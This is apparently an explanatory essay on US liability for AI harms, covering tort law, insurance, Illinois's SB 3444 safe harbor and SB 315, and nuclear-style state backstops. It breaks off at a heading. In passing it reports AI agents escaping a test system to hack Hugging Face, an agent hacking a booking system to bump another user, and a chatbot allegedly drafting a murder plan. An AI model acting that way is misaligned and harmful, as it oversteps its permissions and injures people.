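# AI liability caps, safe harbors and state backstops, and what they concede about the risk

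## How liability and insurance work, and where US law on AI harm stands

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, are already liable for some harms, and US officials and legislators are arguing over how much these companies should owe if a model contributes to a catastrophe. Some proposals would limit what a developer owes, or have the state cover the largest losses. Others would make developers pay even if they took reasonable care. The proposals for limits also raise the question of whether a company that asks not to pay for a disaster its product might cause is admitting something about the product.

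*If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained in September 2026 that AI laboratories were warning of a 10% chance of an extinction-level event while asking for a "liability shield". He plainly took the request as an admission of the risk. The figure appears to come from Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who had called the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade low, and 10% at most. If so, Bessent presented one employee's upper bound as the companies' own estimate, which makes the admission look easier to establish than it is. Whether a request for protection would concede anything without such an estimate is harder to answer, and requires some background on liability law and insurance.

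### What liability is for

Most of the relevant rules belong to tort law, the law of wrongful injury, which US state judges developed case by case. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) lists three purposes for it: compensating the injured, deterring harmful conduct and punishing wrongdoers. Arguments about AI rely mostly on the first two.

Liability compensates victims after an accident, but it can also deter carelessness beforehand. *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (Herbosch, 2025) explains that a firm may skip a safety measure if it expects to lose less in claims than the measure would cost. Suppose a precaution costs $2 million and would remove a 1% chance of a $500 million accident. The expected harm is $5 million, so a company that must pay for all of it has a financial reason to buy the precaution. If its liability is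 capped at $100 million, its expected bill falls to $1 million, which is less than the precaution costs. The same is true of a company with only $100 million in assets, since it cannot lose more than that. Herbosch grants that reputation and conscience may still lead a company to take care when it has no financial reason to.

### Fault, and liability without fault

Negligence is the failure to take reasonable care: a driver looks at a phone and hits a pedestrian. The injured person must ordinarily prove that the driver owed a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused an injury of a kind the law recognizes. One way to decide what care was reasonable is the Learned Hand test, which takes its name from an American judge. Write *B* for the cost of the precaution, *P* for the probability of the harm it would prevent and *L* for the size of that harm. Skipping the precaution is negligent if

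*B* < *P* × *L*.

In the example above, *B* is $2 million and *P* × *L* is $5 million, so the company is negligent if it skips the precaution. If the precaution cost $8 million, skipping it would be reasonable, and the victims of the accident would bear the loss.

Recklessness is worse than negligence. A reckless person knows of a serious risk and goes ahead anyway, like a driver who races through a crowded street for a bet.

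Strict liability applies regardless of how much care the defendant took. A contractor who blasts with dynamite must pay for a neighbor's cracked wall however carefully the crew set the charges. The more familiar version is products liability, under which the seller of a defective product can owe damages without any proof of negligence. Courts have justified this partly by reasoning that a business can bear or insure the loss better than an injured customer can. For AI, though, products liability may be less strict than it sounds. Herbosch points out that liability without fault attaches to manufacturing defects, whereas harmful AI outputs mostly stem from training. Courts would usually treat those as design defects and ask whether the developer could reasonably have made the product safer, which is close to asking whether the developer was negligent.

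A plaintiff who wins gets compensatory damages, which aim to restore what the victim lost. For example, the award for $3,000 of property damage is $3,000. Compensatory damages sometimes also include a sum for pain and suffering. In exceptional cases, courts also award punitive damages for especially bad conduct.

### When someone else does the harm

To prove causation, the plaintiff must show that the injury would not have happened without the defendant's breach, and that the connection between them was direct enough, which usually means that the defendant could have foreseen the injury. Both are difficult to prove when a third person misuses a product, as in many of the feared AI catastrophes.

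In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns to hack and empties a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet. The theft would not have happened without the model, but Ramakrishnan expects virtually all courts to refuse to hold the developer liable merely for releasing a model that teaches well. Courts often dismiss such claims early by ruling that the defendant owed no duty. For instance, they have held that car dealers need not check whether their customers have valid licenses, even though some buyers will foreseeably drive badly.

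OpenAI is now testing how far that reasoning extends. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company has asked a Florida federal court to dismiss a suit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. Another complaint, the subject of Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, alleges that the chatbot fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then drew up a plan for killing him. If a plaintiff can prove something like that, the comparison with the car dealer weakens considerably, because a dealer has no part in the trip after handing over the keys.

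Even when no criminal is involved, a victim may be unable to show that more careful development would have prevented the harm, because carefully built models also fail sometimes. Herbosch suggests borrowing from medical malpractice law, where some courts award damages for a lost chance. They multiply the whole loss by the probability that the carelessness caused it. For a $10 million loss and a 30% probability, the developer would owe $3 million.

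### What an insurer does with the risk

Liability insurance lets a company replace an uncertain and possibly ruinous bill with a regular premium. Suppose 1,000 firms each face a 1% chance this year of a $10 million claim, so the expected loss per firm is $100,000. An insurer covering all of them charges each firm more than that, say $130,000, to cover its expenses, its profit and a reserve for bad years. It collects $130 million and in a typical year pays about ten claims, or $100 million.

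This works if the insurer can estimate the 1% and the $10 million, and if the claims are mostly independent of one another. The estimates depend on past losses and on a guess about whom courts will blame. Douglas, in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, identifies foreseeability and causation as the issues on which AI makes court decisions harder to predict, because models are opaque and fail in unpredictable ways. The claims may also not be independent. If all 1,000 firms run the same model and one flaw causes a loss at every firm, the insurer owes $10 billion but has collected only $130 million in premiums.

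Insurers therefore buy reinsurance, which is insurance against their own large losses. An insurer might cover the first $150 million of a year's claims and pay a reinsurer to cover the next $500 million. The reinsurer can afford this because it also covers storms, earthquakes and shipwrecks around the world, which rarely all cause large losses in the same year. The insurer is responsible for any claims above the combined $650 million. If it fails, the unpaid losses fall on the firms it covered and the people they injured.

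Insurance also changes how strongly liability deters carelessness. An insurer that can tell careful firms from careless ones will charge the careless ones more, so firms save money by being safe even before any harm occurs. If the insurer cannot tell them apart, every firm pays the same premium and has less reason to be careful, which economists call moral hazard.

### The law as it stood in late 2026

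US law has no settled rule on who pays when an AI model or agent causes harm. (An agent is a system that takes actions by itself, such as sending messages or running code.) Ramakrishnan finds that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers. Products liability might also apply, but no state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service.

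Negligence law also has gaps that matter for AI. Ramakrishnan describes an AI sales agent that malfunctions because its developer was careless, and defrauds a customer. A human who did this would owe the money back, but the developer probably would not, because negligence law protects people against purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances, and the agent is not a legal person who can be sued. Ramakrishnan thinks judges could fix this by widening the developer's duty of care, and could let a jury infer carelessness from a sufficiently blatant malfunction. These are proposals, though some lawyers think courts can already draw that inference. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Anat Lior argues that if a driverless car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from that alone, without examining the software.

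There are few precedents. The best-known case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, arose from the death of a 14-year-old who had used a Character.AI chatbot. Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* that a Florida federal court let several of the claims proceed in 2025 without ruling on their merits. The parties then agreed to settle, so the case will probably never produce such a ruling. Plaintiffs keep filing complaints. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) counted eight from state attorneys general and five from private plaintiffs in one week of October in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. Many complaints together can pressure a company into paying, but they don't set a precedent for later courts.

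Under AB 316, which California enacted in 2025, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend against a civil suit by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Lee and colleagues stress that the law is narrow, since defendants can still dispute causation, foreseeability and their share of the fault, and it does not create strict liability.

Responsibility for harm caused by an AI agent may also have to be divided among several parties. Axios describes an Australian who asked an agent for a place in a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped somebody else, which the user presumably did not intend. One company may have built the agent on a second company's model, running on a third company's servers. Lior would put primary responsibility on the frontier laboratory in most cases. Herbosch agrees that developers are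 generally best placed to prevent harm, but would also hold users responsible in proportion to what they understood, as with a doctor who relies on a diagnostic tool despite knowing its error rate. The two positions are compatible for simple tools but diverge for agents that work across dozens of services in one session. *Acting with AI* (2026) warns that such agents create long and partly opaque causal chains that will be hard to analyze under tort law.

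Congress could change all of this through preemption, the power of federal law to displace state law. It could displace all of state tort law or only part of it. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports on a September draft that would impose a federal duty of care on AI firms and override state AI laws. A bipartisan House draft, covered in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models. A ban on AI-specific laws would not necessarily block ordinary negligence suits, so the effect on victims would depend on the exact wording. State legislatures can also narrow liability directly, as Illinois's SB 3444 would for frontier developers.

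### The administration's bet on existing law

In October 2026 the Trump administration was relying on liability instead of new safety rules. Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, considered existing liability law more effective than new regulation, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). Bessent had told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). On October 9 a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, warned developers to report incidents at once and remedy any harm, or face unspecified consequences.

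Bessent's sentence, read literally, describes strict liability. Existing law mostly bases liability on negligence. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts that see AI as socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on its makers under current law. So the administration was promising a stricter rule than the existing law it proposed to rely on.

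In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test system and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Bessent called this the responsibility of OpenAI's management, but whether OpenAI is legally liable is less clear. OpenAI had not sold the agents to anyone, and Ramakrishnan notes that products liability does not cover harm from systems a developer runs only internally. Negligence could apply, but a plaintiff would have to prove carelessness and get around the limits on recovering financial losses. A criminal case would also be difficult because the main federal hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to attribute to an agent acting alone.

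In Stanciuc's report, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that an agent might do something for which prosecutors could charge a person, yet leave nobody liable under existing law. Paul Ohm of Georgetown University was more hopeful. He told a Senate hearing on September 30 that state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's power over unfair and deceptive practices could both support civil claims, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). The two disagree less than these statements suggest. Existing law offers a remedy if a developer was careless and somebody suffered physical injury, but mostly offers none if the developer took reasonable care and the agent did damage anyway. Ohm too urged Congress to adopt strict liability.

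Ramakrishnan raises a different worry, that the threat of liability can discourage developers from investigating their models' dangers, because any findings they write down may become evidence for a future plaintiff. Everyone else depends on that research to learn about the risks. Ramakrishnan calls liability on its own "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse", and wants regulators or neutral experts to check developers' work before harm occurs. This seems the strongest objection to the administration's approach, because it would remain even if the gaps in tort law were filled.

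US law on AI harm still had gaps in December. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, published on December 2, found essential gaps in the law on AI agents, especially concerning the companies that develop the models. Weil's *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, published on October 30, proposed three changes to make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct. Members of Congress had put forward bills to hold developers liable for hacking by their agents, or for harm even when the developers were not at fault, and White House advice in November again addressed developers' liability. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) relays a Reuters report that the Democrats are preparing AI legislation, including on company liability, for January, when they take control of both chambers.

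## Liability caps, safe harbors and immunity for AI developers

Preemption is one of several ways lawmakers or officials could reduce what AI developers owe. People often call all of them liability shields, but they differ in how much an injured person could still collect. Suppose a developer's carelessness leads to a disaster that costs its victims $3 billion, and the developer has the money to pay.

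| Measure | How it works | What the victims could collect from the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Cap of $500 million | The law sets a maximum, whatever the harm | $500 million, shared among them |
| Immunity | The law removes liability for a class of defendants or harms | Nothing |
| Safe harbor | The law removes or reduces liability if the developer met stated conditions | Nothing, or less than the full sum, if it met them; otherwise $3 billion |
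| Preemption | Federal law displaces state law | Anything from nothing to $3 billion, depending on which state laws go and what replaces them |
| Regulatory forbearance | An agency holds back from penalizing the developer | $3 billion |

US law caps liability for nuclear accidents. SB 3444, the Illinois bill that divided OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2026, would instead create a safe harbor. A developer that met the bill's conditions would owe nothing for the largest disasters.

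"Safe harbor" can also mean relief from regulation. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025), OpenAI's chief of global affairs, asked California's governor to treat compliance with federal or international frameworks as compliance with state law. *The Safe Harbor Trap*, a critique of that letter, calls the request "regulatory arbitrage", meaning a search for the easiest rules. The request concerned OpenAI's duties to the state and had no direct bearing on what OpenAI would owe to people its models injured.

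### What SB 3444 would shield

State senator Bill Cunningham filed SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, in the Illinois General Assembly in February 2026. Under the bill, a frontier developer is not liable for a "critical harm" if it did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published two safety documents. The bill applies to anyone who has trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations or more than $100 million of computing.

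A critical harm must kill or seriously injure at least 100 people, or cause at least $1 billion in property damage. It must also come about because the model either helped somebody create or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or did something, with no meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a person did it.

The second requirement excludes many cases. The shield would apply if a terrorist used a model's advice to make nerve gas, but not if the terrorist used it to build an ordinary bomb, however many people died. It would apply if an AI agent attacked a hospital network without human direction and 100 patients died, but probably not if a human hacker directed the agent through the same attack. The bill also would not have affected the suits over the Florida State University shooting or the alleged murder plot in North Carolina. An Illinois statute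 would not bind courts applying another state's law, so after a national disaster some victims might be able to sue while others could not.

Where it applies, the shield removes liability for negligence and any strict liability that courts might otherwise impose. Developers remain liable for recklessness and intentional harm. A developer would probably be reckless if its own tests showed that a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen and it released the model anyway. If the developer missed the danger because its tests were sloppy, it would be only negligent, and the bill would protect it.

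Lior, the law professor who would put primary responsibility for agents on the laboratories, calls this a very low bar in Munis's *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (2026). She argues that a company's state of mind typically doesn't affect its liability for highly dangerous activities. Courts apply that rule to blasting with dynamite, but none has applied it to AI development, and Calo doubts they would. Her objection holds even under ordinary negligence law, which already applies to AI developers, because SB 3444 would require victims to prove something worse than negligence.

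Lior also expects intent to be very hard to prove in cases involving AI. Recklessness might be easier to prove, since internal test results can show what a company knew, but this gives companies a reason not to look for dangers. Ramakrishnan's worry that liability discourages research into dangers applies more strongly to a rule that makes developers liable almost only when they knew of the danger.

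### The hundredth victim

The threshold of 100 people has the odd effect that a developer can owe less when more people are harmed. Suppose a developer's model helps someone release a chemical agent, 99 people die, and a court values each death at $10 million. The developer would owe the families $990 million if they proved negligence, but would owe nobody anything if one more person had died or been seriously injured.

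In court, the developer would then benefit from a higher casualty count and the families from a lower one. If a 100th victim died months later, the other 99 families could lose their claims. The bill also does not require the 100 casualties to come from a single incident, so a developer might try to reach the threshold by combining several smaller ones.

The effect on safety spending is more serious. Suppose a developer faces a 1% chance of an attack that would kill 50 people, and a $2 million precaution would prevent it. At $10 million per death, the developer's expected liability without the precaution is $5 million, so it has a financial reason to pay for it. If the attack would instead kill 500 people, the expected harm rises to $50 million, but the expected liability falls to zero and the developer no longer has that reason.

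A $1 billion liability cap would weaken the developer's incentive to take the precaution less than SB 3444 would. Under the cap, the expected bill for the larger attack would be $10 million, still five times the cost of the precaution. The cap would leave the developer liable for the first $1 billion of a huge loss, whereas SB 3444 would excuse the developer from the whole loss because the loss is huge.

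SB 3444 creates no fund to compensate victims of the largest disasters. There could be a reason to take those disasters out of the courts if someone other than the developer paid the victims, as a state backstop might. Victims could still sue whoever released the weapon, but terrorists rarely have billions of dollars to pay in damages, and an AI agent has no assets of its own.

### What developers would do in return

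To qualify for the shield, a developer must publish a safety and security protocol, follow it until the model's release, and publish a transparency report at release. The protocol summarizes how the developer tests for critical harms, what results it would treat as dangerous, how it would respond, and how it protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The report summarizes the test results and what the developer did about them. The developer may redact both documents to protect security and trade secrets.

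These conditions cover the right subjects but set no standard for any of them. The protocol must state "whether and how" the developer will use outside testers, so a developer that uses none can say so and still comply. It must describe actions that the developer "may take" if a model proves dangerous, which allows the developer to do nothing. The bill assigns no official to judge whether the protocol is adequate. The duty to follow the protocol also ends at release, although the protocol is supposed to describe how the developer will monitor the model afterward. A developer that stopped monitoring a week after release would keep the shield unless a court found the lapse reckless.

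A developer can skip the two documents if it foresees no material difference between the new model and one it has already evaluated in a similar way. The bill is less clear about a model that causes damage before release, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face, because a developer publishes the required report only when it releases the model.

There are also shortcuts. If a developer already has a substantially similar protocol, it can qualify by agreeing to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the European Union's AI Act. Alternatively, it can sign an agreement that gives a US federal agency access to its models for testing and lets the government release information about the results. A separate clause accepts compliance with another state's substantially similar framework. (On a literal reading, the European and federal shortcuts satisfy the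 whole of the subsection that contains the recklessness test, which would protect even a reckless developer. A court would probably read them as covering only the publishing requirements.)

Leading developers were already doing much of this. OpenAI notes in its June 2026 blueprint for federal law (reprinted with commentary in Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*) that US companies have signed the European code of practice and work with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on testing before release. California's frontier safety law had also been in force since January. The largest companies might therefore have gained protection from claims over catastrophic harm without taking any new precautions.

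The bill requires a developer to publish the two documents only if it wants the shield. A developer that publishes neither breaks no rule and remains under ordinary liability law.

### OpenAI's retreat and SB 315

In April 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026) relayed a Wired report that OpenAI supported SB 3444. According to Munis, the company told Wired that the bill's approach reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses have the technology. It told Fortune that it hoped state laws would inform a national framework. These are reasons to want consistent safety rules, but they don't explain why such rules should come with a liability shield.

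Anthropic opposed the bill. Cesar Fernandez, who runs its relations with state and local governments, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That is an exaggeration, because the bill would not protect developers from liability for smaller harms or reckless conduct. Weil's phrase, "near total protection" from liability for extreme events, is more accurate. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and was backing a different Illinois bill, so it had reasons of its own to object. But it also trains frontier models and would have received the same protection, which makes its opposition harder to dismiss as self-interest.

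OpenAI changed its position in May. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* quotes written testimony to the Illinois Senate in which OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer stated that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". She explained that OpenAI had backed the bill because it contributed to a coordinated approach to safety, and had said nothing about the safe harbor. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the bill's text, in which the publishing requirements are only conditions for receiving the safe harbor and would have no effect without it. The bill's sponsor had also described the bill as "an initiative of OpenAI". Still, the change was real, as OpenAI endorsed a much stricter bill, SB 315, at the same time.

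SB 3444 never came to a vote. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), the Senate extended the bill's deadline three times and on May 22 returned it to the Assignments committee, which decides where bills go next. The Senate had passed SB 315 a day earlier, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Organisational requirement in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), reports that this made Illinois the third state, after California and New York, to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, and the first to require annual independent audits. Both Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed SB 315, according to Zimmermann (2026) in *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*.

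Illinois's new law, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, imposes its main duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. From January 2028 they must publish a safety framework, comply with it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that they do. The auditor sees the unredacted documents and may have no financial interest in the developer beyond the audit fee. Frontier developers of any size must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if people are in imminent danger.

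The law also lets a developer comply by meeting a federal standard, but its terms are stricter than those in SB 3444. The federal rules must be substantially equivalent to the Illinois ones or stricter, including on audits, and a developer that chooses them and then fails to meet them has violated Illinois law. Under SB 3444, agreeing to be bound by the European requirements would have been enough.

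Only the state attorney general can enforce SB 315, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. A victim therefore cannot sue a developer merely for skipping an audit. The victim could still sue for ordinary negligence, and the law may help such a suit, because a developer's failure to follow its own published framework is good evidence of carelessness.

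### The case for a safe harbor

The case for safe harbors is stronger than SB 3444 suggests. Under negligence law, a developer learns what counted as reasonable care only after something has gone wrong, when a judge or jury decides. Frontier AI has few precedents and no settled practices, so even a conscientious company has to guess. A safe harbor can set out in advance what the company should do.

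It can also prevent mistaken verdicts. Jurors who know that a disaster happened may think it was easier to foresee than it was. A developer that takes every reasonable precaution might still face a 1% chance of a $10 billion disaster. If juries would wrongly find it careless one time in five, its expected liability is $20 million. It has already taken every precaution that is worth the cost, so it can reduce that liability only by overspending on safety or withholding a useful model.

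If publishing test results protected developers from lawsuits, the fear of being sued could give them a reason to run tests and share the findings, and researchers and governments would learn about dangers sooner.

A safe harbor works if careful developers can meet its conditions and careless ones mostly can't. SB 3444 does badly by this test because it lets each developer write its own standard. It would prevent correct findings of negligence in catastrophic cases as well as mistaken ones.

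It also does little to improve disclosure. The published documents are high-level summaries, and because recklessness remains a ground for liability, a developer that candidly describes a known danger could still lose its protection. Illinois later obtained fuller disclosure through SB 315 without giving up any victim's claim. A future requirement may be so intrusive that developers will accept it only in exchange for a shield, but SB 315's requirements were not.

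Legislators who mainly want disclosure could protect the disclosed documents instead of shielding developers from liability. Federal law already does something like this for aviation, where parties to a damages suit cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence. The airline remains liable, but victims have to prove their case with other evidence. SB 315 offers limited protection of this kind by exempting incident reports from public-records requests.

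A legislature could also give compliance less weight. Khan asks whether following OpenAI's proposed federal framework would be a safe harbor or "merely evidence of due care". If compliance is only evidence, the developer can show the jury that it met the standard, but the jury can still conclude that a reasonable company would have done more. This approach keeps some of the predictability and most of the deterrence, and seems a better fit for a field where today's standard may be outdated within a year.

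### Designs that ask more or cover less

California's SB 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney proposed in 2025, tries to solve the problem of developers writing their own standards. Private bodies approved by the state would decide what adequate care looks like, check for it, and certify AI models. A developer with a certificate would have some protection in suits over personal injury and property damage.

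Much would depend on how good the certifiers were. If developers choose and pay them, a lenient certifier will attract more business than a strict one, unless the state is willing to withdraw its approval. Khan raises the same problem about the audits in OpenAI's blueprint, and adds that a pool of qualified frontier AI auditors does not meaningfully exist yet. Khan suggests that the government could do the audits itself, since there are only about five frontier laboratories to examine. SB 813's protection would also be broader than SB 3444's in one respect, because it would not be limited to disasters and could apply to a claim by a single injured customer.

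If a certificate is a complete defense, a victim loses even with proof that the certifier missed something obvious, whereas that proof can overcome a certificate that only creates a presumption of reasonable care. A presumption would still spare careful developers many lawsuits, and it is much easier to defend while nobody knows how reliable the certificates are. Connecticut may provide some evidence of their reliability, since its legislature, according to Transformer, has passed a bill to create a voluntary pilot program in which independent organizations assess AI systems.

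The RISE Act, a federal bill that Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, is narrower because it concerns AI that professionals such as doctors and lawyers use to serve clients. The developer would be immune from suits over the AI's errors if it published technical documentation about the model and told professionals about the model's known limits. The immunity would not cover recklessness or willful misconduct, and professionals would still have to meet the usual standards of their profession.

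If a doctor accepts an AI system's wrong diagnosis without checking it, the patient loses the developer as a defendant but can still sue the doctor. This fits Herbosch's view that users should be responsible in proportion to what they understand about a tool, because the developer has to supply that understanding first. The doctor also usually carries malpractice insurance that can pay the claim, whereas under SB 3444 the remaining defendant may be a terrorist.

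But if a developer's careless training of a model causes an error that no reasonable doctor would have caught, the patient collects nothing, because the doctor was not negligent and the developer is immune. Such cases will become more common if AI systems come to outperform the professionals who are supposed to check them. The RISE Act has little relevance to catastrophes, though, because it deals with professional services and not with weapons or runaway agents.

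### Proposals that resemble a shield

Some recent proposals use the language of liability limits, or similar numbers, without limiting what victims can claim. OpenAI's blueprint, the hardest to classify, calls for liability rules that preserve accountability for severe harms and do not provide "blanket safe harbors". That wording might still allow a conditional safe harbor like the one in SB 3444. Khan calls the passage "a stance rather than a standard" because it leaves open what level of care developers owe and who could sue.

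The blueprint also asks Congress to preempt state laws that regulate "the same frontier safety risks". If the phrase covers only laws like SB 315, victims keep their claims under state tort law. If courts read it to include negligence suits over the same dangers, preemption could give developers broader protection than SB 3444, without requiring a protocol. Khan expects years of litigation over the phrase unless Congress defines it precisely, and warns that Congress might preempt the state laws before the federal evaluators are ready to replace them.

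At a meeting on November 12, 2026, officials from the White House's Super Intelligence Force urged federal agencies to limit AI companies' regulatory liability for cyber incidents for the next 12 months and possibly longer. *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026) attributes this account to one unnamed official. The aim was to encourage companies to report critical incidents, which the task force had tried to do with threats a month earlier.

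An agency's decision not to fine a company does not prevent people the company has injured from suing it. If an AI agent destroyed a hospital's records, the developer might avoid a federal penalty by reporting the incident promptly, but the hospital could still sue. A developer worried mainly about private lawsuits will therefore still hesitate to file a report that a plaintiff's lawyer might later obtain.

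Anthropic's draft federal bill of October 2026 is easy to confuse with SB 3444 because the two have similar thresholds for harm. *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (Ghaffary, 2026), relying on reporting by Politico, says the bill would let the government block the release of a model that imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an AI beyond human control.

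The threshold in SB 3444 determines whether victims can collect damages after a disaster, while the one in Anthropic's draft, as reported, determines whether the developer may release the model at all, with no mention of limiting damages. Under OpenAI's blueprint, by contrast, CAISI would evaluate the most capable models but could not stop a release. Khan considers this the blueprint's weakest point in dealing with catastrophes, because neither disclosure nor a later lawsuit can undo one.

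A government power to block releases could still affect liability indirectly. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal approval of a medical device before sale barred state-law claims over its safety and effectiveness, unless those claims rested on a violation of federal requirements. The Court relied on a preemption clause in the medical device statute. If Congress gave the government a veto over frontier models and added a similar clause, a developer whose model passed the review might be able to use that approval as a defense against lawsuits by people the model later harmed.

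## State backstops: public reinsurance and indemnity

SB 3444 would have excused developers from paying for the largest disasters without arranging for anyone else to pay. Under a state backstop, the government commits to pay liability losses above what developers and private insurers cover. The money goes to people the developer has injured, either directly or through the insurers that owe them.

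Loan guarantees and bailouts sound similar to liability backstops, but neither requires anyone to have been injured. Under a loan guarantee, the state repays a company's lenders if the company cannot. OpenAI's finance chief suggested roughly this in 2025 when she mentioned a federal backstop for buying chips. In a bailout, the state rescues a company's creditors or shareholders from a bad investment. A liability backstop can still benefit shareholders if it comes with a cap, because the developer keeps the money it would otherwise owe victims.

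A backstop usually sits above two private layers. The first is liability insurance, which the law requires developers to buy. The second is an industry pool that every developer pays into, either in advance or after a disaster. The state starts to pay when the loss exceeds both layers, and it stops at an upper limit. If the state covers losses between $20 billion and $100 billion, it pays $10 billion of a $30 billion loss. It pays $80 billion of a $130 billion loss, and somebody else bears the last $30 billion.

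The state can charge developers premiums in advance, or it can recover its money afterwards through a levy on the industry, known as recoupment. Recoupment avoids the need to estimate the risk, which setting premiums requires, but it works only if the industry survives the disaster with enough income to pay the levy.

### The Price-Anderson Act

Most of the AI proposals borrow from the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 because utilities were unwilling to build nuclear reactors if one accident could ruin them. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the current terms. Each reactor site must carry $500 million of private liability insurance. If an accident costs the public more than that, the owners of all large U.S. reactors share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. The 95 participating reactors can supply $15 billion through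 this second layer. A 5% surcharge can bring the total from both layers to about $16.3 billion, which is the cap on the industry's liability for one accident.

After a $5 billion accident, for example, the insurer would pay $500 million and the owners would pay the rest, about $47 million for each of the 95 reactors. The owner of the damaged reactor would pay the same amount for it as a careful owner elsewhere would pay for an undamaged one.

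The second layer consists of reactor owners' promises to pay later. To protect the owners' finances, the act limits their payments to $24.7 million per reactor a year, so the pool yields at most $2.3 billion a year and would take more than six years to pay out in full. If victims need the money sooner, the U.S. Code's *Indemnification and limitation of liability* section directs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, to ask Congress for an advance or borrow from the Treasury. The owners' later payments repay that money with interest.

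In exchange for the cap, reactor owners take on all liability for nuclear damage to the public, even if a supplier caused the accident. After a severe release, they must also waive most of their legal defenses, so a family that had to abandon its house would not need to prove that anybody was careless.

Above the cap, the act makes a political promise. Congress will review the accident and "take whatever action is determined to be necessary" to provide full and prompt compensation. The president must send Congress a compensation plan within 90 days of a court's finding that claims may exceed the cap. But the act sets aside no money for this and doesn't identify a source for it. Congress could vote to use general taxes, or it could levy the reactor owners, which the U.S. Code expressly permits. It could also vote for less than the victims lost. (The Supreme Court gave weight to this promise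 when it upheld the cap in 1978.)

Under the original Price-Anderson Act, the federal government covered $500 million above $60 million of private insurance for nuclear accidents. The federal share shrank as the industry's grew, and it effectively disappeared for large reactors in 1982, according to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a draft of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's report to Congress. Federal indemnity survives mainly for small reactors and for contractors at the Department of Energy's nuclear sites. Ordinary nuclear power plants now have a liability cap and an industry pool, with no guaranteed public money above them. AI proposals often describe the federal government as a third layer that pays once the industry's money runs out. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report by 37 authors from insurers, universities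 and AI companies, presents the act this way. An AI scheme in which the state owed tens of billions of dollars would go well beyond the current nuclear precedent.

The upper layers are also untested. The worst US accident, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, led to about $71 million in claims and legal costs, all within the first layer. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* reports that adjusters paid evacuated families advances for living expenses within days. The system worked well in that case, but the accident was small. The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan cost the public more than $90 billion. The Congressional Research Service calculates that a similar US accident, with releases from three reactors at one site, would have a liability limit of $47.8 billion. Congress would have to decide what to do about the remaining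 costs of more than $42 billion.

### How large is the nuclear subsidy?

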